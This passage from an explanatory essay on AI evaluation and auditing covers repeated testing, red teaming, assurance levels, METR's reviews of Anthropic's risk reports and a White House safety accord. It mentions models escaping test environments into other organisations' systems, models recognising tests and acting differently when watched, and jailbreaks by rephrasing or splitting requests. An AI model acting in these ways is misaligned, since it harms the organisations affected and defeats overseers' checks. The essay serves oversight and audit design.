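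They propose running the same tasks again in conditions like ordinary use and comparing the results. If nobody can build a realistic version of the task, they would treat the claim as unsettled. The Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, quoted in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, wants auditors to examine real use directly by sampling a model's behaviour "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, head of the nonprofit AI lab Transluce, replies that random samples of real use don't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both seem right, so a developer probably needs realistic tests before release and samples of real use afterwards.

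### Who ran the test, and what did they leave out?

A developer that tests its own model can repeat the test until it likes the result. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If the developer runs the 300-trial test ten times and publishes only the best run, the chance that the published run shows no failures rises to about 40%. Readers therefore need to know how many times the developer ran the test as well as how the model scored.

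Rumman Chowdhury, who then led the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complained in a keynote that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). Published results are hard to check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. Small changes in the instructions can change a score, so these differences don't necessarily mean that anyone cheated. But 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting that another tester would need to reproduce them.

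*Audit Cards* looked at a different gap, the missing context around a test. It drew on 25 earlier papers to list what a reader needs to know, including who the evaluators were, what access they had and who paid them. It then checked 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside organisations.

| What the report disclosed | Reports out of 20 |
|---|---|
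| Some limitations of the evaluation | 18 |
| The evaluators' expertise | 12 |
| The evaluators' access to the model, computing power or time | 7 |
| How the evaluators were chosen, conflicts of interest or contracts | 3 |
| What would make the findings out of date | 0 |

Even the three reports in the fourth row mostly described arrangements for the people who provided human comparison scores, not for the evaluators. The last row matters most to a buyer, because they can't tell whether the findings still apply after an update.

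The researchers scored how much each report disclosed, not how good the evaluation was, so a careful evaluation could score badly. Their sample was also small and ended in early 2025. Rules may have been part of the problem. The researchers examined 21 laws, standards and company policies. Only eight required or recommended disclosing matters such as how evaluators were chosen and paid, and only two required or recommended disclosing what access and resources evaluators had.

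### Two kinds of red teaming

The calculation for a clean result works for ordinary users but not for attackers, who try to make the model fail and can repeat whatever works. If one person publishes instructions for getting round the health filter, thousands of recruiters could use them the next day, even if the filter had stopped 99.9% of earlier attempts. For deliberate misuse, the effort needed to break a safeguard is therefore often more informative than an average failure rate.

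Clients give red teamers two jobs: measuring that effort and looking for harms that nobody has thought of.

To discover harms in the hiring tool, the vendor might invite recruiters, employment lawyers, disabled applicants and security specialists to spend a week testing it and recording anything that worries them. At the workshop that Stanford HAI covered, Victoria Westerhoff, who led Microsoft's AI red team, stressed that a diverse team makes for more diverse testing, and that testers need to understand a product well to see how it could do harm. Suppose one tester notices that the summary describes a man's year off as "travel" and a woman's as "family leave", although neither résumé gives a reason. The vendor then knows that the problem exists but not how common it is, so it should build an evaluation with thousands of paired résumés to measure how often it occurs. OpenAI's Lama Ahmad told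 the same workshop that the company's external red teaming leads to new evaluations in this way.

To test the health filter, the vendor needs a stricter protocol that fixes the version, defines a failure as any response that names or implies an illness, and sets the attackers' time, tools and knowledge of the filter. Suppose 20 specialists have eight hours each and three get through, the quickest after five hours. The vendor can then say that the filter held against all 20 for five hours and against 17 of them for eight. But it can't claim that the filter is 85% effective, because a determined attacker may have a week, or may learn the method from one of the three.

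| | To discover unknown harms | To test a known safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | People with varied backgrounds, including those the system affects | Specialists in attacking that kind of safeguard |
| Protocol | A broad brief, few restrictions and careful notes | A fixed version, a definition of failure, and limits on time and tools |
| If they find something | The harm is possible, but its frequency is unknown | The safeguard fails against that much effort |
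| If they find nothing | They may have looked in the wrong places | The safeguard held against these attackers for this long |
| Next step | Measure how often the harm occurs | Repair the safeguard, then repeat the old attacks and try new ones |

The vendor should expect some attacks to succeed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that attacks on safeguards had become less successful but still worked relatively often, and that users could sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Brundage and colleagues recommend borrowing from penetration testing, in which a company hires specialists to break into its computer systems. These testers combine several small weaknesses into one serious attack, then work with the company to fix the weaknesses.

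### Continuing to evaluate after release

Even a perfect test before release could not show whether the hiring tool makes hiring better. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue in *The Law of Evaluation* that this is the main gap in how people evaluate AI. They compare benchmarks, red teaming, impact assessments and audits, and conclude that none can establish what difference a system makes, because that requires a control group. For example, a benchmark might show that a medical model diagnoses accurately, but not whether patients do better in hospitals that use it.

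Their comparison is slightly too neat, because some red teaming does have a comparison group, although most does not. They cite a 2023 RAND study that had red teams plan biological attacks and compared teams that had a language model with teams that had only the internet. The model did not make the plans more viable, but the study tested models far weaker than today's.

Ho and colleagues want organisations to add pilot tests, randomised trials, quality checks and regular performance measurement, and to continue some of these for as long as they use a system. Two of them helped run a trial of an AI assistant for staff who handle unemployment benefits in Colorado. The staff liked it, and performance was better than historical figures. But it saved no time compared with a control group. An agency that had relied on user feedback or a before-and-after comparison might have bought it to save time.

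Ho and colleagues call an evaluation "legally grounded" when it rests on duties and powers already in public law. In the United States, the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires federal agencies to set goals and report on results, and the Evidence Act of 2018 requires them to plan studies of important questions. Procurement rules let agencies demand prototypes and require vendors to supply evidence that a product meets the contract. Guidance from the White House's budget office in 2024 and 2025 applied similar ideas to AI, but a new administration can withdraw such guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

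The weakest part of the paper's case is the record of these laws, which it describes frankly. Some agencies set goals they knew they could meet. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI uses in 2024 that could affect people's rights, yet its 2025 evaluation plan mentions none of them. The Treasury employs over 100,000 people but has fewer than five full-time staff dedicated to evaluation. More legal duties will not help much unless somebody pays for independent evaluators. Private companies mostly fall outside these laws, though they could copy the methods.

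Buyers can also unknowingly give up the right to evaluate a system. Ho and colleagues describe a leading law school that nearly signed a licence forbidding any "test or review" of an AI system. The vendor dropped the restriction after last-minute negotiations.

Randomised trials are slow, and they can't be used to study catastrophes, because it would be unethical to run a trial to see whether a model causes one. For rare and severe harms, evaluators have to rely on capability tests, staged situations and reports of near misses, all of which give weaker evidence about real use than trials do.

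### Can evaluations stand in for audits?

Developers tend to treat outside evaluations as one kind of evidence among several. Ahmad told the 2024 workshop that OpenAI needed red teaming, specialist assessments and independent research because the technology was changing quickly. Krywko reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September 2026 and proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies to confirm that the companies were slowing the development of more capable models. Testing a released model could not confirm this, because the company might have a stronger one in training.

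Critics emphasize what tests leave out. Chiodo, who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that test environments "cannot be trusted alone" and that auditors mainly need to talk to staff. Deborah Raji, who has worked on AI audits at Mozilla, told the workshop that audits should cover the whole system of people and technology around a model. She also wanted some uses of AI banned, a question that test scores cannot settle. Brundage and colleagues say that even rigorous model evaluations cannot support every safety and security claim, because risk also depends on the company's computing hardware and decisions.

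Evaluations are still useful. Brundage and colleagues credit government testers in Britain and the United States with finding problems that developers fixed before release, though few companies publicly document how they respond to such findings. Outsiders can also review a company's reasoning about its test results, as the evaluation organisation METR has done for Anthropic.

Whether an evaluation can replace an audit depends mainly on what the company claims. If the hiring vendor says that fewer than one summary in 1,000 mentions an applicant's health, an independent tester can check most of what the employer needs to know by running the tool on 3,000 realistic résumés. But if the vendor says that it retests the tool every time the developer updates the underlying model, the employer needs an auditor to compare the vendor's test records with the dates of those updates.

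## Who does the work and how strong a conclusion it supports

The vendor may offer to find and pay this auditor. Whether the employer should accept depends on how free the auditor would be to report bad news and how much confidence the auditor would express in its conclusion.

### First, second and third parties

People often describe independence by numbering the parties, but they number them differently. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, in their paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT, call an examination first-party if the developer's own staff carry it out, second-party if an outsider does it under a paid contract with the developer, and third-party if the outsider has no such contract. In ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary of conformity assessment, the second party is instead a person or organisation with a user's interest in the thing examined, typically a customer. The standard's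 third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest, but the definition doesn't mention who pays.

Suppose an AI laboratory hires a firm to check whether it follows its own safety policy, and announces a "third-party audit". The announcement is correct under ISO/IEC 17000 if the firm is independent. Groves and colleagues, however, use the term for an auditor whom the laboratory neither chose nor paid, and Birhane and colleagues would call the same firm an internal auditor.

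Payment gives the client leverage over the auditor. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems, treats a certifier's income from its clients as a threat to its impartiality. Financial auditors face the same threat, but an accounting firm with 300 clients can lose one without much harm. A firm that audits only the most advanced AI developers might have five possible clients, and if it loses one for being too strict, the other four will probably hear why.

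Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and using standard contract terms to make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor, as X may have done when it replaced FTI. People moving between the industry and audit firms would have to wait before starting the new role. Brundage and colleagues also call for an urgent search for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

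An assessor that takes no money from an AI company may still not be fully independent of it. METR, a nonprofit, says that it is funded by donations and that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Under an unpaid agreement, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

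Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were bound by the rules for accountants, who generally may not audit people they have lived with or dated.

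The point about authority is hard to dispute, since METR examines Anthropic by invitation. It is harder to tell how much the social ties affect METR's judgment. METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic several times this year, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do. But Anthropic had the right to block publication of at least one of those reviews, so outsiders can't be sure that the published reviews are typical of what METR would have written if Anthropic had no such right.

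### What an accountant's conclusion claims

Independence makes a conclusion more credible but not stronger, because an auditor with no ties to the vendor may still have spent only one afternoon on the work. Accountants therefore state the level of assurance their work supports, and their standard ISAE 3000 (Revised) allows two levels.

For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and then states an opinion. For limited assurance, she does less work and accepts a higher risk, but she must still do enough to give readers some meaningful confidence. She words this conclusion negatively, saying that she found nothing to suggest the claim is materially wrong. An agreed-upon procedures engagement provides neither level of assurance, because the practitioner reports findings without drawing a conclusion.

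Take the hiring vendor's claim that fewer than one résumé summary in 1,000 mentions an applicant's health. The three reports might read like this:

| Engagement | How the practitioner would put it |
|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, the vendor's statement is fairly stated in all material respects." |
| Limited assurance | "Based on the work described, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the vendor's statement is materially wrong." |
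| Agreed-upon procedures | "We ran version 3 on 3,000 résumés drawn from the client's list. Two of the summaries mentioned health." |

The same evidence can be enough for one level of assurance and too little for another. Two failures in 3,000 trials is a rate of 0.067%, within the vendor's limit of 0.1%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 0.21%. A careful practitioner probably wouldn't give a positive opinion on that evidence alone, and would want about 6,300 trials with no more than two failures. She might well give limited assurance, since nothing she found suggests that the claim is wrong. ISAE 3000 sets no percentage for either level, so another practitioner could draw the line elsewhere.

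The phrase "nothing has come to our attention" is only as reliable as the search behind it. A practitioner could write it sincerely after asking the vendor's engineers only three questions. The standard therefore requires a limited assurance report to summarise the work done and to warn readers that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement. If an engineer mentions that the vendor left long résumés out of its tests, the practitioner has to investigate until she can say whether the claim is materially wrong.

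Under the standard, the practitioner also may not substitute her best guess for missing evidence. If the vendor refuses to let her run the tool, she qualifies her conclusion, declines to give one, or withdraws from the work where the law allows it, depending on how much evidence is missing.

### How access limits the conclusion

Outsiders who assess AI systems usually lack some of the evidence they need. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper, Ezell and colleagues, is the standard account of the problem and distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model itself, including its weights (the numbers set in training) and its internal activity as it runs. Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, such as its training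 data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need the second and third kinds of access for rigorous work. An auditor with the weights can mount stronger attacks on safeguards, look for the internal causes of a failure and retrain the model briefly to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. They also argued that companies could allow this without losing their secrets, for example by having auditors work on site under a confidentiality agreement.

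Access to staff is worth adding as a separate category, because they know things that nobody wrote down. The table applies this to the vendor's language model and the concern that it infers applicants' health.

| What the examiner can reach | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The model mentions health in some summaries, and how often it does so in tests | Whether a model that stays silent could still guess |
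| Model internals | Whether brief retraining makes it guess, and whether there are signs that it recognises tests | How it came to behave this way, and which unflattering tests the developer dropped |
| Documents | Whether the training data included medical records, and how many times the developer ran each test | Whether staff follow the procedures on paper |
| Staff | Who decided to release it, and what worried them | Whether they are being frank |

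Each row gives the examiner a broader view, but after the first row she depends more on the company. She produces the outputs herself, but the documents and interviews come from people with an interest in what she concludes, so she has to check them against other evidence, such as server logs or a second interview.

In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, using the same kind of remote connection that customers use. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, so METR would have needed more and harder tasks to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgment relied on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

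Three months later, for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic provided METR with scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member who follows the models' research abilities. METR also had access to the model and its reasoning for ten business days and ran a few tests of its own. It had far more evidence than in June, most of it from Anthropic.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that most third-party assessments still relied on public information and publicly available products. When developers did grant more access, they usually did so under individual contracts whose terms were rarely public, and developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

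In October, Anthropic went further than any of this by announcing "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), in line with its pledge under a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The update asks that evaluators hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, responded that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work, but she has a point, because six people with broad access to a large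 company still have to know where to look.

### Four assurance levels for advanced AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell a brief outside test from a deep investigation. The levels differ in how much the auditors can see, how much of the company they examine and how much they accept without checking.

| Level | What the auditors rely on | What they can speak about | Feasible now? |
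|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company tells and shows them | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Yes: the best of existing practice in January 2026, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | Risks across the company as well as in a system | A near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art |
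| AAL-3 | Evidence that leaves few assumptions unchecked | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Evidence that would expose any significant deception by the company | The same range, even if the company is trying to mislead them | Not yet |

Brundage and colleagues would match access to the level and scope of the audit. Auditors might need access to a model's internals, the training process, information on how the company allocates its computing power, records of its safety decisions, and its staff. If material is too sensitive to hand over, a few members of the audit team could read it on site, or an AI system could summarise it for them.

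They also think auditors should state what would make a conclusion out of date. A finding about a model may become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes the model or the software around it, whereas a finding about how managers make decisions should last longer. They would therefore have auditors study the parts of a company that change slowly in depth from time to time, return after a new release or a serious incident, and run automated checks continuously on whatever changes daily. By this standard, METR's ten days with Mythos 5.1 could support a conclusion about that model, but hardly one about Anthropic.

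The top level, AAL-4, requires more than a financial audit does. An accountant who gives reasonable assurance on a company's accounts has looked for fraud but doesn't promise that there is none, because managers who forge documents and collude can fool a competent auditor. AAL-4 auditors would have to rule out, for instance, that an AI laboratory was training a second model on rented computers it had never mentioned. Nobody yet has a dependable way to do that, and Brundage and colleagues call for research and trial audits to find one.

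One drawback of a single scale is that it combines the breadth of an audit with the strength of its evidence, and an audit can have one without the other. An auditor might establish one narrow fact about one model beyond reasonable doubt but form only a tentative view of the whole company. The narrow fact may be more useful to an employer choosing a hiring tool, even though the broad audit would score higher on the scale.

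Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations, such as METR, that would carry out or promote such audits. This gives them a stake in the proposal, although they don't all endorse every claim in it. Their admission that half the scale is out of reach is more believable because they have this stake.

### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low. Its longest argument concerns misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. This argument rests on eight claims, many with a stated degree of confidence. The report rates the expected harm from known misalignment as "low", and considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that shows up across all kinds of situations and that nobody has noticed. If a model did have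 such a flaw, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Other claims cover the models' covert capabilities, misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and deliberate tampering. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of this argument, published on 20 October. The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they ran no tests of their own for the review and could not check the report against the company's records. Anthropic engaged them before it announced employee-like access, and they expect different terms in future.

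Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR says the changes it made after hearing from Anthropic were minor and did not alter any of its conclusions. The public version of Anthropic's own report did have redactions, which turned out to matter.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk was low as of July 2026, but for a different main reason. METR thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it put much less weight on their alignment training or the safeguards around them. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

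METR's reason for agreeing limits how long its conclusion holds. If a risk is low because a model is well aligned, the next model may be safe for the same reason, but if it is low because the model isn't very capable, the conclusion becomes less reassuring with each more capable release. Anthropic lists sudden changes in capability among its report's limitations. A headline such as "METR agrees that risk is low" would be accurate but would omit the reason, which readers need in order to judge the next model.

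"External review", the term METR uses, is the best name for this exercise, though anyone who cites it should add that it was a review of a document. It was not an evaluation, since METR measured nothing new, or a compliance audit, since no rule defines how small a chance of catastrophe counts as "low". It fits the UK government's broad definition of assurance but not an accountant's. An assurance practitioner in accounting who thought the evidence far from adequate could not have given even limited assurance, and would have had to qualify her conclusion or decline to give one.

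In May, METR had drawn the same distinction between a true conclusion and a proven one. Anthropic had argued in February that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how people used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that one missing answer had been counted as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on that company's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

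### More access for METR, less for its readers

The October review was less extensive than one METR had done a year earlier. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts and other materials, answered questions in writing and let METR interview staff. METR also agreed then that the risk was very low.

In November 2026, METR published two further documents, this time based on extensive non-public data. In one of them, the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An outsider with only the public report would have struggled to challenge Anthropic on such a specific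 point. However, the October and November reviews covered different sections of the August report, so comparing them doesn't cleanly show how much access helps.

The other document shows that an assessor with deep access may be unable to share key evidence with the public. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

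This is a fair reason for secrecy, and the table is much better than saying nothing. But METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't check whether they would have interpreted it differently. METR avoided this problem earlier in the year, in a trial assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

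### When independence matters less

CDEI thought compliance assurance needs outside examiners but open-ended work does not. Discussions of third-party risk assessment in 2026 suggest that the need for outside examiners depends instead on whether readers can check the evidence themselves.

In notes on the forum LessWrong, Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. For example, a tester who breaks into a company's network generates a fact about its security, and an analyst then considers that result alongside fifty others to judge the overall risk. The two jobs take different skills, and Buck finds it odd that papers such as *Frontier AI Auditing* don't separate them. He expects outsiders to generate only a small share of the relevant facts when AI is at its most dangerous, with companies reporting the rest.

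If that is right, insisting on independence at every step would be futile and may also be unnecessary. Suppose one of the hiring vendor's own engineers finds that the summaries describe men's and women's years off differently. Anyone with the tool can repeat the test, and the engineer had no reason to invent an embarrassing result. Her employer's interests matter much more if she reports that she looked for such problems and found none. CDEI's view is therefore right for open-ended work that finds harms, but much less convincing when such work finds none.

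Buck also discusses assessors who read private evidence and publish only a conclusion, along the lines of "based on private facts, things look OK". He calls this "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an insult, and he puts METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage risk report in this category. It lets a company share secrets with an assessor without making them public. But readers who cannot see the evidence can only ask whether the assessor is competent and free to speak, so their confidence depends almost entirely on the assessor's independence.

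Cotra, who works at METR, would rather publish as much of the evidence as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust their judgement on every hard scientific question. Publication also makes it easier to judge the evaluators and harder for a company to get away with hiring an overly friendly one. Cotra accepts that publication has limits. In its investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR described its methods but didn't share its prompts or code.

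The same reasoning applies to bounded harms, where it contradicts CDEI. If an employer published anonymous records of who applied and whom the hiring tool selected, a rejected applicant could calculate the impact ratio. It would then hardly matter who had calculated it first, although someone independent would still have to confirm that the records were complete.

Companies may share less if they expect everything to be published, and assessors disagree about how to treat what a company withholds. Some assume the worst, which gives the company a reason to disclose more, while others give their best guess. Buck recalls that AI Lab Watch, a site that rated developers, once marked Google down on security because it had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible because they believed they knew the security rating was wrong. Best guesses avoid that problem,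 but they reward a company for hiding anything worse than the assessor would have assumed. Accountants mostly handle this by refusing to give an opinion without evidence. METR gave its best guess in October and said how little evidence supported it, which is more useful to careful readers than no opinion but easier to misquote.

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, says third-party assessments can confirm a developer's claims, add independence and bring in extra expertise. A developer that wants to know whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon needs biologists for that expertise, and paying them and requiring confidentiality makes little difference to what they discover. The first two benefits disappear if the developer can choose the question, edit the answer or withhold it.

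The Forum's members are the companies under assessment, and treating outside work as a supplement to their own lets them decide when outside work is needed. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria instead of confirming the ones a company has picked. They would still let the company correct factual errors before publication. Allowing corrections is sensible because a company often knows its own systems best, and an auditor who gets a basic fact wrong will be easy to dismiss.

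The trade union representative's inquiry could work the same way. The employer's own staff could interview recruiters and applicants if the union helped choose whom they interviewed and could read the notes, with names removed. If the employer would release only a two-page summary, the union should ask for an outsider to write it.

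## Writing laws, contracts and pledges that ask for the right tool

The employer can refuse the union's request unless it has already signed something that gives the union a say. Similarly, an auditor needs a contract clause to rerun the tool, and a buyer needs one to have recruiters take over after a bad result. The vendor will agree to such clauses more readily before anyone has found a problem.

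A text that asks for an examination should settle nine things. The table shows how the employer's contract might settle them for a bias check, and how far the White House accord settles them. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed this two-page accord on 29 September 2026, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Most of the accord's wording appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The deadline comes from Stan's summary of a White House statement of 3 December.

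| What to settle | Contract for the hiring tool | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Let the employer stop relying on the tool if it treats women worse | Give companies, customers and the public confidence |
| Subject matter | Version 3 at this employer's cut-off score, January to June | Each company's controls, monitoring and detection, with no named model or period |
| Criteria or open question | Women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's | Whether the controls work "as intended" |
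| Assessor | A firm the employer chooses, with no other work for the vendor | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" |
| Access | All application records, and the right to rerun the tool | Nothing specified |
| Form of conclusion | Pass or fail, with an inconclusive result counting as a fail | "Independent assessments" |
| Reader | The employer and the union | A committee of the company's board |
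| Deadline | Report by 31 August | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, with no date for a report |
| Consequence of a bad result | Recruiters read the résumés by hand until the tool passes a retest | The board committee sees that the company fixes the problem |

If a drafter leaves a row blank, somebody else will fill it in later, and that is usually the company under examination.

### What "auditor" leaves open

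Under the accord, each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An outsider will then assess both, and an independent committee of the board will receive everyone's reports. The committee is the best part of the design because it means the outsider's report goes to people who don't run the controls.

The outsider's own job is much vaguer. A company could do any of the following and still claim to have kept its promise:

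- Hire an evaluator who tests the safeguards by trying to get harmful answers from a model, but never reads a log or talks to staff.
- Hire the firm that helped design the controls. Desai, whose own firm sells AI assurance, objects that the accord doesn't define independence, assessors' qualifications or how to handle conflicts of interest.
- Limit the work to one model, one month or one kind of risk.
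- Adopt easy controls, since the company decides what it intends them to do.
- Receive the report in 2029.

Stan's list puts the deadlines in an awkward order. Each company must hire its auditor, form the internal team and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, and the company also aims to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. The company therefore hires its auditor before there are standards to audit against, and the committee may review compliance before the auditor has reported on it. One advantage of hiring early is that the auditor can warn the company if a draft standard is too vague to check. But the auditor shouldn't write the standard, because it would then be judging its own work.

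A summit accord can't be expected to be as detailed as an audit contract. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the accord was "a start", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company will still have to agree terms with its auditor, in what accountants call an engagement letter, and that letter will probably settle most of the nine points. If the six companies published their letters, outsiders could compare them without any change to the accord.

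### The clause as a compliance audit

The phrase "as intended" comes closest to asking for a compliance audit of controls that the company has described. A usable version might read:

> By 31 January 2027 the company will publish a numbered list of its safety controls for models in training, internal use and release, with each control's purpose and what counts as its failure. The independent board committee will appoint an audit firm that did not design or advise on these controls. The firm will examine whether each control worked as described from 1 February to 30 April. It may inspect logs, test the controls and interview staff without a manager present. By 30 June the firm will publish an opinion on each control, state its level of assurance and list any control it could not judge. If a control failed, the company will not release a more capable model until it has repaired the control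 and the firm has retested it.

The company would have to keep some details in a confidential annex, because a full description of a control can help people evade it. Where possible, it should also define failure as a number. Suppose one control requires staff to review every alert about a model contacting an outside system within 24 hours, and the company counts more than 1% late as a failure. As with the 300 clean résumé summaries, a random sample of 300 alerts is barely large enough to support a pass, even if none was late. If three were late, the late rate in the sample is exactly 1%, and the auditor needs a larger sample to conclude much.

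Accountants already do similar work for computer services. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on a service provider's controls in areas such as security. The fuller type of examination also covers how those controls operated over a period. Desai reports that the American accountants' institute and AIUC, an AI certification body, now offer this examination with a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

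SOC 2 also covers whether the controls are suitably designed. The clause above and the accord both omit this, so a useless control that staff operate perfectly would pass. To prevent that, someone other than the company has to define what a good control is. The six companies have agreed to meet regularly to write shared safety standards, which could eventually provide that definition, although the companies would still be setting the standards they are assessed against.

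### The clause as an open-ended risk review

If the worry is that the controls miss something, the clause has to ask a question instead of setting a test:

> From 4 January to 31 March 2027 a review team will investigate how the company's models could cause severe harm that its present and planned controls would miss. The company may suggest topics but may not exclude any. The board committee will choose half the team and a government testing institute the other half. The team may interview any employee and may test models without identifying itself. By 30 April the team will publish its findings, the evidence for each, its confidence in them and what it could not examine. It will not give a pass or a fail. The company may remove details that would help an attacker, but the team may state where the company did so and whether this affects a conclusion. Within 30 days the company will answer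 each finding in public, giving either a repair and its date or a reason for not making one.

Several of these terms respond to problems that Krywko describes. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, says a million documents are no more use to an auditor than none, and that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. The terms allow the audit team to test without identifying itself because researchers at Transluce found that models adapt to the person they think they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they thought they were talking to AI company employees.

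The sentence on removed details will be the hardest to negotiate. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he kept a right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that were just unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves any such right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question". Some redaction seems unavoidable, because an absolute right to publish would sometimes give attackers instructions for an attack. The draft clause leaves out "proprietary" because the word could cover almost anything inside an AI company.

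The two clauses would catch different failures. Mascellino mentions four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. If a company blocks 40 known routes out of its test environment, an auditor could confirm that all 40 blocks work and give a clean opinion, and a model could still leave by a 41st route the next week. A review team might have found that route by asking engineers what worried them. But the team could easily miss that nobody reads the alerts from the 40 blocked routes at weekends, which the auditor would have seen in the logs.

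A company that can pay for only one of these this winter should start with the review. The review can begin before the new standards exist, and an audit of controls that have run for less than a month wouldn't establish much.

### What happens if someone breaks the promise

A law, a contract or a pledge can include the same nine points, but the last one, the consequence, works differently in each. A regulator can fine a company for breaking a law. Under a contract, the employer can withhold payment from the vendor, but a rejected applicant usually can't enforce the contract because she didn't sign it.

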